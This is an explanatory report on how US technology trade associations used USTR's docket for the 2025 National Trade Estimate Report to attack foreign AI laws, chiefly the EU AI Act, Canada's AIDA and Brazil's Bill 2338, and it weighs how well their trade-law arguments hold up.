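# US technology industry filings on foreign AI laws for the 2025 National Trade Estimate Report

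## How the comment process works and why the 2025 round was contested

The National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers (NTE Report) lists each year the foreign government measures that hinder US exports, investment abroad and electronic commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates and enforces US trade agreements, has published it since 1985. Before each edition, USTR opens a docket, a public file for written comments, where anyone may argue that a measure should or should not be listed.

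In October 2024 several US trade associations used the docket for the 2025 edition to complain about foreign laws on artificial intelligence (AI). They named the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and bills that had not yet passed, such as Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and Bill 2338 in Brazil's Senate. The associations were already arguing with USTR about the purpose of the report's list of trade barriers. That spring the agency had cut dozens of digital measures from the 2024 edition, on the ground that governments may regulate in the public interest. The same reasoning might keep AI laws off the list.

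### What Section 181 requires

Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress added in 1984, requires the report. The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Estimates of barriers to market access*, directs USTR to "identify and analyze" foreign acts, policies or practices that are significant barriers to, or distortions of, US exports and US direct investment abroad. Congress added electronic commerce to the barriers covered in 1998. USTR must also estimate how much each measure distorts US commerce and, where feasible, how much more Americans would have sold or invested without it. USTR must submit the report to the President and to committees of both houses of Congress by 31 March.

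Congress did not define "significant" in Section 181, but it told USTR to consider the measure's relative impact on US commerce, the available data on its effects, the extent to which an international agreement covers it, the advice of official advisory committees, and the actual growth of US business in the country concerned. These factors do not include the foreign government's reason for adopting the measure, and that omission became a large part of the argument in 2024.

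A listing has no legal effect of its own. It does not establish a treaty breach, raise a tariff or oblige the other government to do anything. In the foreword to its *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024), USTR explained that the report covers significant barriers whether or not they break international trade rules, so a very high tariff can be listed even if it is lawful. To retaliate, USTR needs a separate proceeding, such as a case under Section 301 of the same Act, which allows it to investigate foreign practices and respond with measures such as tariffs.

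A listing does bring attention from Congress. USTR must report any action it has taken against a listed barrier, or its reasons for taking none. After publication, it must also consult the committees about how to respond, including through possible Section 301 investigations. Getting a law listed is therefore useful to an association, but much less useful than a ruling.

### The notice of 3 September 2024

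USTR opened the 2025 round by publishing its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (89 Fed. Reg. 71775). The agency gave the public until 17 October, a little over six weeks, to comment. It named 64 export markets, including the EU, Canada and Brazil, and invited comments on others too.

USTR sorted barriers into 14 categories. Nine have little to do with AI regulation: import policies, food safety and plant and animal health, government procurement, investment, subsidies, competition, state-owned enterprises, labor, and environment. An AI law could fall under any of the other five. USTR did not mention AI in the notice, so the last column below is an interpretation of the agency's examples.

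| Category | USTR's examples | An AI rule that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers to trade | Discriminatory or needlessly restrictive standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment | A duty to test or certify an AI system before sale |
| Intellectual property protection | Inadequate patent and copyright regimes, trade secret theft | A duty to show source code to a regulator |
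| Services | Discriminatory licensing, local-presence requirements, unreasonable limits on what services firms may offer | A duty on foreign AI providers to appoint a local representative |
| Electronic commerce/digital trade | Restrictions on internet-enabled services, other restrictive technology requirements | Almost any duty on AI that a company supplies online |
| Other barriers | Measures that span several categories or affect a single sector | A general AI law that does several of these things at once |

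The choice of category affects how much a filer has to prove. Someone who calls an AI rule a technical barrier has to argue that the rule is unnecessary or discriminatory. The digital trade category includes "other restrictive technology requirements", which is a much looser phrase.

USTR asked commenters to give the title of each law and describe their concern, with particular emphasis on practices that may violate US trade agreements. This gave associations a reason to write in the language of trade law. The two rules that come up most are national treatment, which requires a government to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, and most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires it to treat suppliers from one foreign country no worse than those from another. Filers could also complain about laws that broke no agreement. USTR promised to keep material it left out of the report for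 possible use in later talks with trading partners, so a complaint could be useful to the filer even if the report omitted it.

The agency also asked commenters to estimate, to the extent possible, how much exports, investment or electronic commerce would increase if the barrier were removed, and to explain their method. Commenters were to place the figure in one of four bands, divided at $25 million, $100 million and $500 million.

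There are good reasons not to expect much from such figures. USTR acknowledged in the 2024 foreword that no estimate of the added cost of non-tariff measures is readily available, that data on services exports are very limited, and that printing an industry's estimate does not mean endorsing it. An AI law is a non-tariff measure that mainly affects services, so both data problems apply. Nobody had yet had to comply with a bill such as AIDA, so there were also no lost sales to count.

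Filers could keep business secrets out of the public file if they certified that the information was confidential and that they would not customarily release it, marked the pages that contained it, and submitted a second version for the public. USTR posts only the public version, so a filer whose posted comment contains no figures may still have given some to USTR.

### Finding the filings, and who wrote them

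Anyone can read the public filings by searching for docket USTR-2024-0015 at regulations.gov. Each round has its own docket. USTR opened the one for the following edition, USTR-2025-0016, with its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025). The two notices have almost the same title, so it is easy to open the wrong year's docket. USTR also told filers who discussed more than one country to attach a separate document for each, so an association's complaints about Brazil and the EU may be in different attachments.

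Six associations recur in the debate over foreign AI laws:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet, computing and communications companies.
- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents technology companies across hardware, software and services.
- BSA | The Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that make software for other businesses.
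- The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every size and in every sector.
- The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) represents US companies, in many industries, that trade and invest abroad.
- The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the consumer technology industry and runs the CES trade show in Las Vegas.

Some of the largest technology companies belong to several of the industry groups that filed comments. When three of these groups make the same complaint about the same law, that is some evidence of how much the industry cares, but it is not three independent findings that the law restricts trade. USTR draws first on its own staff, the Departments of Commerce and Agriculture, other agencies and US embassies, and uses public comments as a supplement.

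### The quarrel over the 2024 report

The dispute began in October 2023, when USTR withdrew its support for proposed World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that would have protected cross-border data flows and source code and barred data localization, the requirement that companies store or process data inside a country. More than 40 associations, from pork producers to reinsurers, later protested to the White House in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 04 15 Association Letter on Digital Trade* (2024). By then they also objected to the NTE Report that USTR had published on 29 March 2024, which omitted many of the earlier digital entries.

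Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, defended the cuts in a press release (USTR, 2024) as a return to the report's "stated statutory purpose". She argued that the list had, over the years, come to include measures regardless of whether they were valid exercises of a government's authority. Her examples were South African efforts to make the economy more equitable after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and restrictions on trade in endangered species. Few people would defend including those measures, but none of them concerned digital trade, where the associations saw losses.

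In the report's foreword, USTR said the report's purpose was to identify barriers that the US government "seeks to remove". It also affirmed that every trading partner has a sovereign right to pursue legitimate public purposes, except where the facts of the case show that the stated purpose is a pretext. An unnamed USTR spokesperson, quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Barrier Report Shrinks as Businesses Fret*, said USTR would first ask whether a measure was an effort to regulate in the public interest and, only if it was not, whether it was a significant barrier.

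The associations set out their case in the National Foreign Trade Council's memo to Congress of 12 April 2024, *USTR's Flawed Approach to Digital Trade*. Fifteen organisations signed it, including all six listed above. They wrote that USTR had analysed the data localization rules of 24 countries in 2023 but only seven in 2024, and had dropped at least 80 digital measures from the report.

Critics of the industry counted differently and found the same trend. Bailey and Camarillo (2024) welcomed the change in *The 2024 National Trade Estimates Report*, an analysis for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They found that the number of countries with digital barriers had fallen from 37 to 22, and the number of subsections on data localization from 17 to three. Nobody disputed that the cut was large, though its size depends on what is counted.

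The two sides did dispute whether USTR had the right to make it. The associations argued that the words "identify and analyze" impose a duty. They added that Section 181 lists factors for USTR to weigh, and a foreign government's public purpose is not one of them; had Congress wanted USTR to judge that question, it would have said so. They also relied on the requirement that USTR explain why it has taken no action against a listed barrier. Congress evidently expected USTR to list some barriers without acting on them, which is hard to reconcile with listing only barriers the government is trying to remove.

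That last point is the best one in the memo, and the rest is slightly overstated. Congress asked USTR to report only significant foreign trade barriers and left the agency to decide which those are, but in places the National Foreign Trade Council and its co-signatories wrote as though USTR had to catalogue "all" of them. They also conceded that a listing need not lead to enforcement, saying that it puts a country "on notice".

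Murphy (2024), writing as the US Chamber's head of international affairs, argued instead that many of the deleted measures broke promises foreign governments had made in trade agreements, and that a government cannot claim a sovereign right to do what it has agreed not to do. Murphy's main example was the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. WTO rules can forbid a measure that disadvantages foreign firms in practice even if its wording treats all firms alike. This argument works even if Tai was right about the purpose of the list, but it requires an actual breach, and Murphy asserted one without citing any ruling. Anyone using the same argument against an AI law has to show how that law treats American suppliers worse than others.

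Tai gave her fullest answer in writing to the Senate Finance Committee. The hearing was on 17 April 2024, but the written answers mention events of 13 September, and Public Citizen was quoting them by 17 October, so Tai's office finished them while the docket for the 2025 report was open. Senator Mike Crapo had asked whether the statute called for any inquiry into a foreign government's justification. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Ambassador Tai*, Tai (2024) cited the legislative history, saying Congress had wanted USTR to consider "vigorously utilizing existing authorities" against the barriers it identified. She concluded that the exercise was "not simply listing barriers, but listing barriers the United States then seeks to remove", and that the United States does not seek to remove measures that protect the public.

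Tai made a narrower textual argument to Senator Todd Young. She said that Congress wrote "electronic commerce" in Section 181, not "digital trade", and that the definition it borrowed refers to "information", not "data". This does little to support the wider case, because the same definition covers the sale, licence or delivery of services over the internet, which includes most commercial AI. USTR's own notice also put electronic commerce and digital trade in a single category.

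Senator Maria Cantwell asked Tai why USTR would fight for aircraft and car makers, whose industries are heavily regulated, but not for digital exporters. Tai replied that the digital economy, which includes emerging technologies such as AI, remains largely unregulated in the United States, and that the administration and Congress need "policy space" in trade agreements to deal with it. The associations had already rejected this reasoning in April, arguing that trade rules had never stopped Congress from legislating and would not stop it from legislating on AI, because US agreements contain exceptions for legitimate public policy.

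Preserving policy space, or the freedom to regulate, is a better reason for refusing to sign a binding rule than for shortening the list of foreign trade barriers. USTR can name a foreign AI law as a barrier without committing Congress to anything. The drawback would be political, because opponents of a similar US bill could point out that the government had already called such laws trade barriers.

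That worry is central to Public Citizen's *Comment to the Office of the United States Trade Representative* (2024), filed in the same docket on the last day. The group called the NTE Report a "corporate hit list" of public interest measures that helps companies attack similar policies in the United States, and it quoted Tai's answer to Crapo with approval. To rebut the charge that USTR had abandoned the technology industry, it pointed out that 22 jurisdictions still had sections on digital barriers, compared with 28 in the 2020 report. The choice of 2020 helps the group's argument, because the drop from the 37 that Bailey and Camarillo had counted in the 2023 report is about 40 percent rather than about 20.

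Public Citizen praised USTR for adding labor and environmental abuses as categories in 2022 and asked for more of them. It also asked USTR to confine the report to "actual trade policies" such as tariffs and quotas, which is hard to reconcile with the first request. The group did not mention AI, but it objected especially to listing public interest laws that treat domestic and foreign firms alike, which is how supporters of an AI law would usually describe it.

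Despite the deletions, the EU AI Act stayed in the 2024 report. Under intellectual property, USTR complained that drafts of the Act lacked strong and consistent protection for proprietary information in source code that companies would have to disclose to the authorities. The agency had therefore already accepted that an AI law could be a trade barrier, and the associations had to persuade it to accept broader objections. They maintained that a barrier only had to be significant, in which case evidence of heavy costs to US exporters might be enough. Under Tai's test, they would also have to show that the law was discriminatory or that its public purpose was a pretext. They could not be sure which test would apply to the finished report, because the filing deadline fell less than three weeks before a presidential election.

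## What the filings said about the EU AI Act

Unlike the Canadian and Brazilian bills, the EU AI Act was already law when the docket closed. It had entered into force eleven weeks earlier, on 1 August 2024, so filers could quote its final wording. The comparison with that wording below covers entries from NFTC and CTA. It omits what CCIA, ITI, BSA and the US Chamber wrote about the EU in this docket, so their absence does not mean they had no complaints.

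### What the Act requires, and when

The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law (Kaminski 2026, *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*). A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and national authorities police the market afterwards. How much the company must show depends on what the AI is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and assess the system against the rules before sale. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties.

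Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. Fines can reach 7 percent of global turnover, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*.

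The Act as adopted phased these duties in over three years:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

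None of these duties yet applied to anyone on 17 October 2024, so whatever the associations wrote about the Act's effects was a forecast.

### NFTC's three complaints

The National Foreign Trade Council's *Comments Regarding the Compilation of the National Trade Estimate Report* (2024) has three paragraphs on the Act, with three complaints. Each complaint depends on something that was still unsettled at the time.

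The first is about technical standards. The Act describes duties for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is writing the standards. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities presume that a system built to it complies with the law, as Chambers explains, so most companies will want to use it. NFTC warned that these standards might differ from existing international ones such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. US companies would then have to adapt to requirements that exist only in the EU.

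This was a fair concern. Some divergence was always likely because ISO 42001 covers how a company runs itself, while the Act covers whether a particular product is safe for the people it affects. A company could have excellent management and still sell a hiring tool that fails the Act's requirements.

NFTC could also have made a stronger trade-law argument on this point. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2025) argues in *From transparency to standards* that this requirement is increasingly important for AI rules, and that the TBT Committee has become a place where governments can question each other's AI laws early. However, the agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to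 AI inside a medical device than to a model that customers use over the internet.

The second complaint is about the public summary of training data that the Act requires. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template that the European Commission was still drafting. NFTC wrote that the template could expose developers' trade secrets if it required granular disclosure. The concern was real, because developers guard their choice of training data closely. But lawmakers had already addressed it in Recital 107, where they wrote that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law and are not binding, so this was no guarantee. NFTC should still have mentioned Recital 107, particularly as it quoted the recital immediately before.

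The third complaint is about that recital, number 106, and concerns copyright. It is the only one of the three that NFTC tied to a rule against discrimination. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which includes AI training, unless the rightsholder has opted out. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether such copying is fair use. Copyright law is also territorial, so only US law governs copying onto servers in the United States. Stieper and Denga (2024) point out in *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act* that developers could therefore avoid European opt-outs by choosing where to train.

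The EU AI Act requires providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. Under Recital 106, they should comply with that law wherever the model was trained. The National Foreign Trade Council argued that if the Act "imposes more stringent requirements or compliance costs on AI models trained outside the EU", it could contravene the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle.

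### Why MFN is a poor fit

To show a breach of MFN, the United States would have to find a third country whose AI providers the EU treats better than American ones. Excusing Japanese companies from the copyright policy requirement, for example, would be an obvious case, but the Act contains no such exemption and imposes the same duty wherever a model is trained. The European Commission's *Recital 106* page reproduces the adopted wording, which covers "any provider". Stieper and Denga read the binding provision behind it, Article 53, as applying to all providers without exception.

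A lawyer could try to argue that the rule discriminates in practice. In a 1997 dispute over the EU's banana imports, WTO appeal judges accepted that the MFN rule for services covers discrimination in effect as well as in wording. Compliance might cost less for companies from a country with copyright rules like the EU's than for American companies. But that is a weak basis for a claim, because the extra cost would come from the difference between the two countries' own laws, and the EU would be asking the same of both.

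National treatment fits better because it compares foreign suppliers with domestic ones, and NFTC compares models trained outside the EU with models trained inside it. Soprana, in a thesis on AI policy and trade law, explains that an AI measure affecting trade in services is subject to the general obligations and specific commitments of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). MFN is a general obligation, but national treatment binds a government only in sectors where it has made a commitment, so the United States would first have to show that the EU's commitments cover AI models. It could then argue that identical rules still put American suppliers at a disadvantage, since the GATS test covers the conditions of competition as well as the wording of the law.

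Even so, Recital 106 would be difficult to challenge. Lawmakers wrote in its last sentence that the rule is needed for a "level playing field", so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. NFTC ended its quotation just before that sentence. Developers that train in France already have to respect the opt-outs, and under the recital, those that train in California should do the same. The rule also concerns the place of training rather than the company's nationality, since an American firm may train in Ireland and a French one in Virginia.

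Article 54 of the Act explicitly treats foreign companies differently. It requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which EU providers do not have to do. Neither NFTC nor CTA mentioned this in their entries on the Act, although NFTC listed a similar Hungarian requirement on the next page. A representative costs little for a large developer, which may be why nobody complained. In trade law terms, Article 54 was still a more natural example than the one NFTC chose.

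NFTC's complaint about Recital 106 was really about the Act's reach, which is a separate question from whether the Act favours one country over another. Stieper and Denga conclude that, on the broad reading they favour, a developer selling in the EU must take account of opt-outs by authors anywhere in the world. An American novelist's opt-out could therefore affect an American company's training run in the United States, even if a US court would call the copying fair use. They also describe a narrower reading, on which the company needs a copyright policy but has to apply EU opt-outs only where EU copyright law already governs the copying. That reading would remove most of the burden on training in the United States. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) also asks whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders.

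NFTC qualified its claim about the AI Act with the word "if". It was much more confident about SecNumCloud, a French certification scheme for cloud services that limits foreign ownership, which it called an apparent "clear violation" of WTO rules. This difference in confidence roughly matches the strength of the two cases. Even the SecNumCloud citations were imprecise, since NFTC relied on Article XVIII of GATS, which covers additional commitments, when national treatment is in Article XVII.

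Other parts of the Act may be more open to challenge under trade agreements. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, a 2024 article in the Journal of International Economic Law, finds "potential for conflict" between the Act's bans on certain AI systems and both agreements. NFTC did not complain about the bans. CTA did, but it was describing drafts of the Act.

### CTA's entry and the draft law

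The Consumer Technology Association (2024) wrote that the EU adopted the Act in August 2024 and that it would take effect in August 2026. Two paragraphs later, it wrote that the proposal was entering its final phase and that adoption "may happen as early as November". The first statement is slightly wrong, because the regulation dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force in August. The second is about a year out of date. The association seems to have added a new opening to an entry from the autumn of 2023, when the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating.

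This matters because CTA's four objections are to a law that had changed in the meantime.

The clearest case is data quality. CTA called the duties for high-risk AI unworkable and gave as its example a requirement for "error-free datasets". The Commission's 2021 proposal did require, without qualification, that training data be free of errors and complete, and engineers had good reason to call that impossible. But the adopted Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. James Davenport, who leads one of the JTC 21 working groups, quotes this text in his 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. A company can meet the adopted standard with imperfect data if it has made a serious effort. How much effort is enough is open to argument, but CTA did not raise that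 question.

Its objection to the bans is just as dated. CTA wrote that their scope varied widely between the Commission's proposal and the positions of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. By October 2024 the Act had a single list of bans, in Article 5. CTA could have complained that the listed bans were vague, as CCIA's *2023 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024) had that February. CCIA gave the example of biometric categorisation, where a loosely worded ban might catch companies that sort people this way to find and reduce bias in their own systems.

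Whether the definition of AI is too broad is harder to judge. CTA said it captured common software that nobody would normally call AI. That criticism was plausible for the 2021 proposal, which counted statistical methods and search techniques as AI. Lawmakers later replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as CCIA noted. The adopted definition depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Some borderline cases remained, and the Commission did not publish guidelines on the definition until 2025.

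CTA's best-supported complaint was that risk levels were uncertain. The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex but exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission had until February 2026 to give practical examples, so in October 2024 a company with a borderline product had to guess whether it was exempt. CTA also said it was unclear how responsibility was divided between developers and the businesses that use their systems. The final Act partly resolves this by giving each group its own duties and setting out when a business takes on the developer's, but CCIA was still making the same complaint a year later.

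CTA added that the EU's "digital sovereignty" agenda, which aims to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology, had influenced the rules on general-purpose AI. This is the claim in the entry that comes closest to meeting Katherine Tai's test, because it suggests a protectionist motive behind the stated public purpose. CTA cited no evidence for it, such as a provision of the Act or an official's statement. NFTC made the same suggestion more forcefully in a passage on EU "technology sovereignty" near the start of its list of digital barriers. It included AI among the areas in which EU rules "discriminate against U.S. companies", but its entry on the Act does not support so strong a claim.

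### Shared wording and missing figures

NFTC and CTA filed separately, but their passages on the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation match almost word for word. Both groups wrote that the Commission had published rules on foreign subsidies "in July" without giving the year, which was 2023. One may have copied the other, or both may have used text from a shared member or an earlier filing, but either way USTR received the same analysis of these laws twice.

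The NFTC and CTA filings have no complaints about the AI Act in common. NFTC wrote about standards, training data and copyright, while CTA wrote about definitions, risk levels, high-risk duties and bans. Neither filing therefore corroborates the other's complaints about the Act.

CTA's entry resembles the summary that CCIA published in February 2024 to accompany its filing for the previous NTE Report. Both call the Act a "first-of-its-kind" regulation that could spread "as businesses adapt to EU-specific requirements", and both say the duties for high-risk AI may be technically impossible to meet. The most likely explanation is that trade associations share text and update it unevenly.

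Neither association estimated how much the Act would cost US exporters, although USTR had asked for a figure in one of four value bands. This is a serious gap in the case for calling the Act a significant barrier. The large figures in the filings were for the whole US digital export market ($517 billion, cited by NFTC) and the US consumer technology industry ($505 billion, cited by CTA). A precise estimate would have been guesswork because no duties were yet in force, but an association could have estimated the cost of assessing one high-risk system or said how many of its members sold one in the EU.

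CCIA filed on the same day as the other two. In a press release about its comments, CCIA (2024) listed "emerging restrictions on AI-enabled services and technologies" among the key barriers, without naming the EU Act. In February 2024, CCIA's summary of EU barriers for the previous edition had listed the Act under "Other", together with the EU's media freedom and foreign subsidies laws. In October 2025, its summary for the following edition, in *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2025* (2025), placed the Act in a new category, "Potential Challenges to the Development of AI", which contained three EU measures out of a total of 67.

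CCIA's arguments changed too. In the earlier summary, CCIA called the threshold of 10^25 operations arbitrary and said it could discriminate against US companies because they had built most of the largest models. This is a national treatment argument, that a neutral rule mainly burdens foreigners, and it is better than NFTC's point about Recital 106. The obvious answer is that the threshold applies equally to a European model of the same size. CCIA left the argument out of its short 2025 entry on the Act and wrote about delayed standards, overlap with ISO, disclosure of training data, vague definitions and fines. Three of those five points are close to what NFTC had raised in 2024 or follow directly from it.

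### What became of the feared rules

The Commission published its template for the training-data summary in July 2025, shortly before the duty began to apply. Developers have to describe their data by type of source: public datasets, licensed data, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. For scraped pages, they must also name the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They do not have to list individual works. A competitor could learn something from the list of domains, but far less than from the full mix of data, so the template does not require the granular disclosure that NFTC feared.

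The think tank Bruegel says that the vague wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models "rescues developers", because "only a brief narrative of data sources is required", and leaves the Commission's AI Office wide discretion. CCIA still described the disclosure requirements as "extensive" in October 2025, three months after the template came out.

NFTC's warning about standards proved largely right. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard for quality management instead of adopting ISO 42001. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public comment only at the end of October 2025, nine months before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply. A company already certified under ISO 42001 faced a second standard whose final version was not yet on sale.

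The delay gave the industry its best practical argument, and the Commission largely accepted it. In November 2025 it proposed an "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act that would postpone the high-risk duties until standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text in May 2026. It delays compliance deadlines, as CCIA reported under a headline accusing the negotiators of missing opportunities. It also adjusts the penalties for small and medium-sized companies, according to Chambers.

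The Commission did not propose postponing the basic duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The postponement therefore covered the high-risk rules that CTA had called unworkable, but not the training-data summary or the copyright policy, which were two of NFTC's three complaints.

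## What the filings said about AI bills in Canada, Brazil and other countries

Outside the EU, the associations mostly objected to laws that had not been passed. On 17 October 2024, AIDA was before a committee of Canada's House of Commons and Bill 2338 was before a committee of Brazil's Senate, while Australia, Japan and Vietnam had only proposals or drafts. The objections below come from CCIA, NFTC and CTA and are not a full count of the industry's objections. BSA (2024) filed on the same day, but the page announcing its comments names no country or law.

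### What it means to list a bill

Section 181 covers foreign "policies" as well as acts and practices, and a bill that a government has put before its own parliament can fairly be read as a statement of its policy. AIDA meets that description because Canada's government wrote it. Bill 2338 is a weaker fit because it came from the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, rather than from the executive. A strict reader of Section 181 would leave out both bills because a bill restricts nobody, but USTR had not been strict in practice. It had criticised the EU AI Act in its 2024 report on the basis of drafts.

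Associations have a reason to complain about a bill before it becomes law. A ministry can still amend it easily, and an entry in the NTE Report gives American diplomats a complaint to raise during that time. But the text keeps changing, so a complaint can be out of date before USTR reads it. Public Citizen called the report "a value judgment" about policy priorities. That criticism is stronger for a bill than for a law in force, because the US government would be taking sides in another country's legislative debate.

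CCIA's regional summaries of its full filing, *Comments for the 2025 USTR National Trade Estimate Report* (2024), reported how many of the listed barriers were still in development. The count was 30 of 69 in the summary for the Americas and 77 of 220 in the one for Asia and the Pacific, both titled *2024 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024). CTA put proposed and existing measures in separate annexes. NFTC mixed the two, so readers have to work out from each entry whether a law is in force.

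### Canada: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, publish a plain description of it, and tell the minister if the system was likely to cause material harm.

CCIA first objected, reasonably, that the bill's definition of AI was vague. The bill covered systems that process data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, using machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique". That last phrase could include a great deal of ordinary software.

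CCIA was also right that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. But it overstated the danger when it warned that companies would have to decide for themselves whether a system was high-impact, and face a fine if they got it wrong. Until the regulations existed, there were no criteria for a system to meet. The real problem was that companies could not plan, and members of parliament could not tell how much of the economy they were voting to regulate.

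The government had already offered to fix both problems. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and brought the definition of AI closer to the OECD's. The committee had not adopted the amendments by October 2024, so CCIA described the bill's text correctly, but it should have mentioned them. The Consumer Technology Association was fairer. It still feared an overly burdensome result, but it said the government seemed open to amendments on high-impact systems and on dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, the businesses that use a developer's system.

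CCIA and NFTC understated the bill's maximum penalties. Both gave the maximum as 3 percent of global revenue, but that limit applied to breaches of the bill's ordinary duties, for which the maximum fine was 3 percent or C$10 million, whichever was greater. For the gravest offences, it was 5 percent or C$25 million, whichever was greater, and individuals could go to prison. Both associations also described criminal enforcement as new in AI regulation, without explaining how it would work. A company could be convicted and fined for breaching an ordinary duty unless it had taken due care. Prison was reserved for conduct such as knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then happened.

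CCIA added that vague drafting could lead to the disclosure of trade secrets. Under the bill, the minister could demand records and order an audit, but could not make a company publish confidential business information. CCIA did not cite the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which restricts governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale. Regulators may still ask for source code in a specific investigation, and that exception would probably have covered most of what AIDA allowed.

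CTA mainly argued that AIDA was "loosely modeled" on the EU AI Act and could make it harder for companies to run the same systems across North America. "Loosely" is accurate because AIDA had a heavily regulated category, as the EU Act does, but lacked the EU Act's list of banned practices and its requirement to assess a system against official standards before sale. The concern about divergence is also reasonable, though Canada was not the only source of divergence. The United States had no general federal AI law for Canada to align with, and Colorado had passed its own statute in May 2024 with duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems.

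CTA left out the heading for Canada in its annex of proposed measures, so its complaint about Bill C-27 appears under "Brazil", where USTR's staff could easily have missed it.

None of the three associations claimed that AIDA would treat American companies worse than Canadian ones. The National Foreign Trade Council came closest, warning of a "massive compliance burden" on leading US researchers and developers, but that is a claim about cost. By contrast, CCIA wrote that Canada's digital services tax would cost US companies up to $2.3 billion a year and eliminate as many as 3,140 American jobs, that its revenue thresholds spared most Canadian competitors, and that it broke commitments under the USMCA and at the WTO. For AIDA, CCIA gave no figure and named no agreement. The cost of a 3 percent tax on known revenues is much easier to estimate than the cost of obligations on a class of systems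 nobody has defined, so the missing figure is understandable, but it weakens the complaint, as it did for the EU AI Act.

CCIA's other Canadian entry on AI concerned a discussion paper rather than a law. The Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's competition law, had published the paper and invited comments until July 2024. CCIA answered that the generative AI market had many participants and that existing rules were sufficient. Those may be good answers to the Bureau's questions, but Canada did not restrict anyone's exports by asking whether it needed new rules.

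AIDA never became law because Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, said the new government would put less emphasis on regulation.

### Brazil: Bill 2338

CCIA and NFTC raised nearly the same objections to Brazil's Bill 2338. Both said the bill took a "blanket" approach that would cover "everyday business functions" and did not clearly distinguish developers from deployers. They also objected that developers would have to pay for Brazilian content used in training. CTA did not mention the bill, but it listed another Brazilian bill on digital platforms.

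The National Foreign Trade Council wrote that the payment rule "could essentially prevent" generative AI features from being developed or used in Brazil. CCIA made a similar but more confident claim, that the rule "would effectively result in" that outcome. Neither group explained why developers would leave rather than pay, or estimated what they would owe.

The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, eight weeks after the filing deadline, and it met some of these objections:

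| Complaint in October 2024 | The bill as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|
| Heavy duties on low-risk uses | Impact assessments only for high-risk systems; a preliminary risk assessment, compulsory for every system in the 2023 text, became optional for most |
| No clear line between developers and deployers | Separate definitions, and separate lists of duties for high-risk systems |
| Payment for Brazilian content used in training | Kept, for works protected by copyright |

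Senators also removed social media recommendation and content moderation algorithms from the high-risk list, which mattered a good deal to the largest American platforms.

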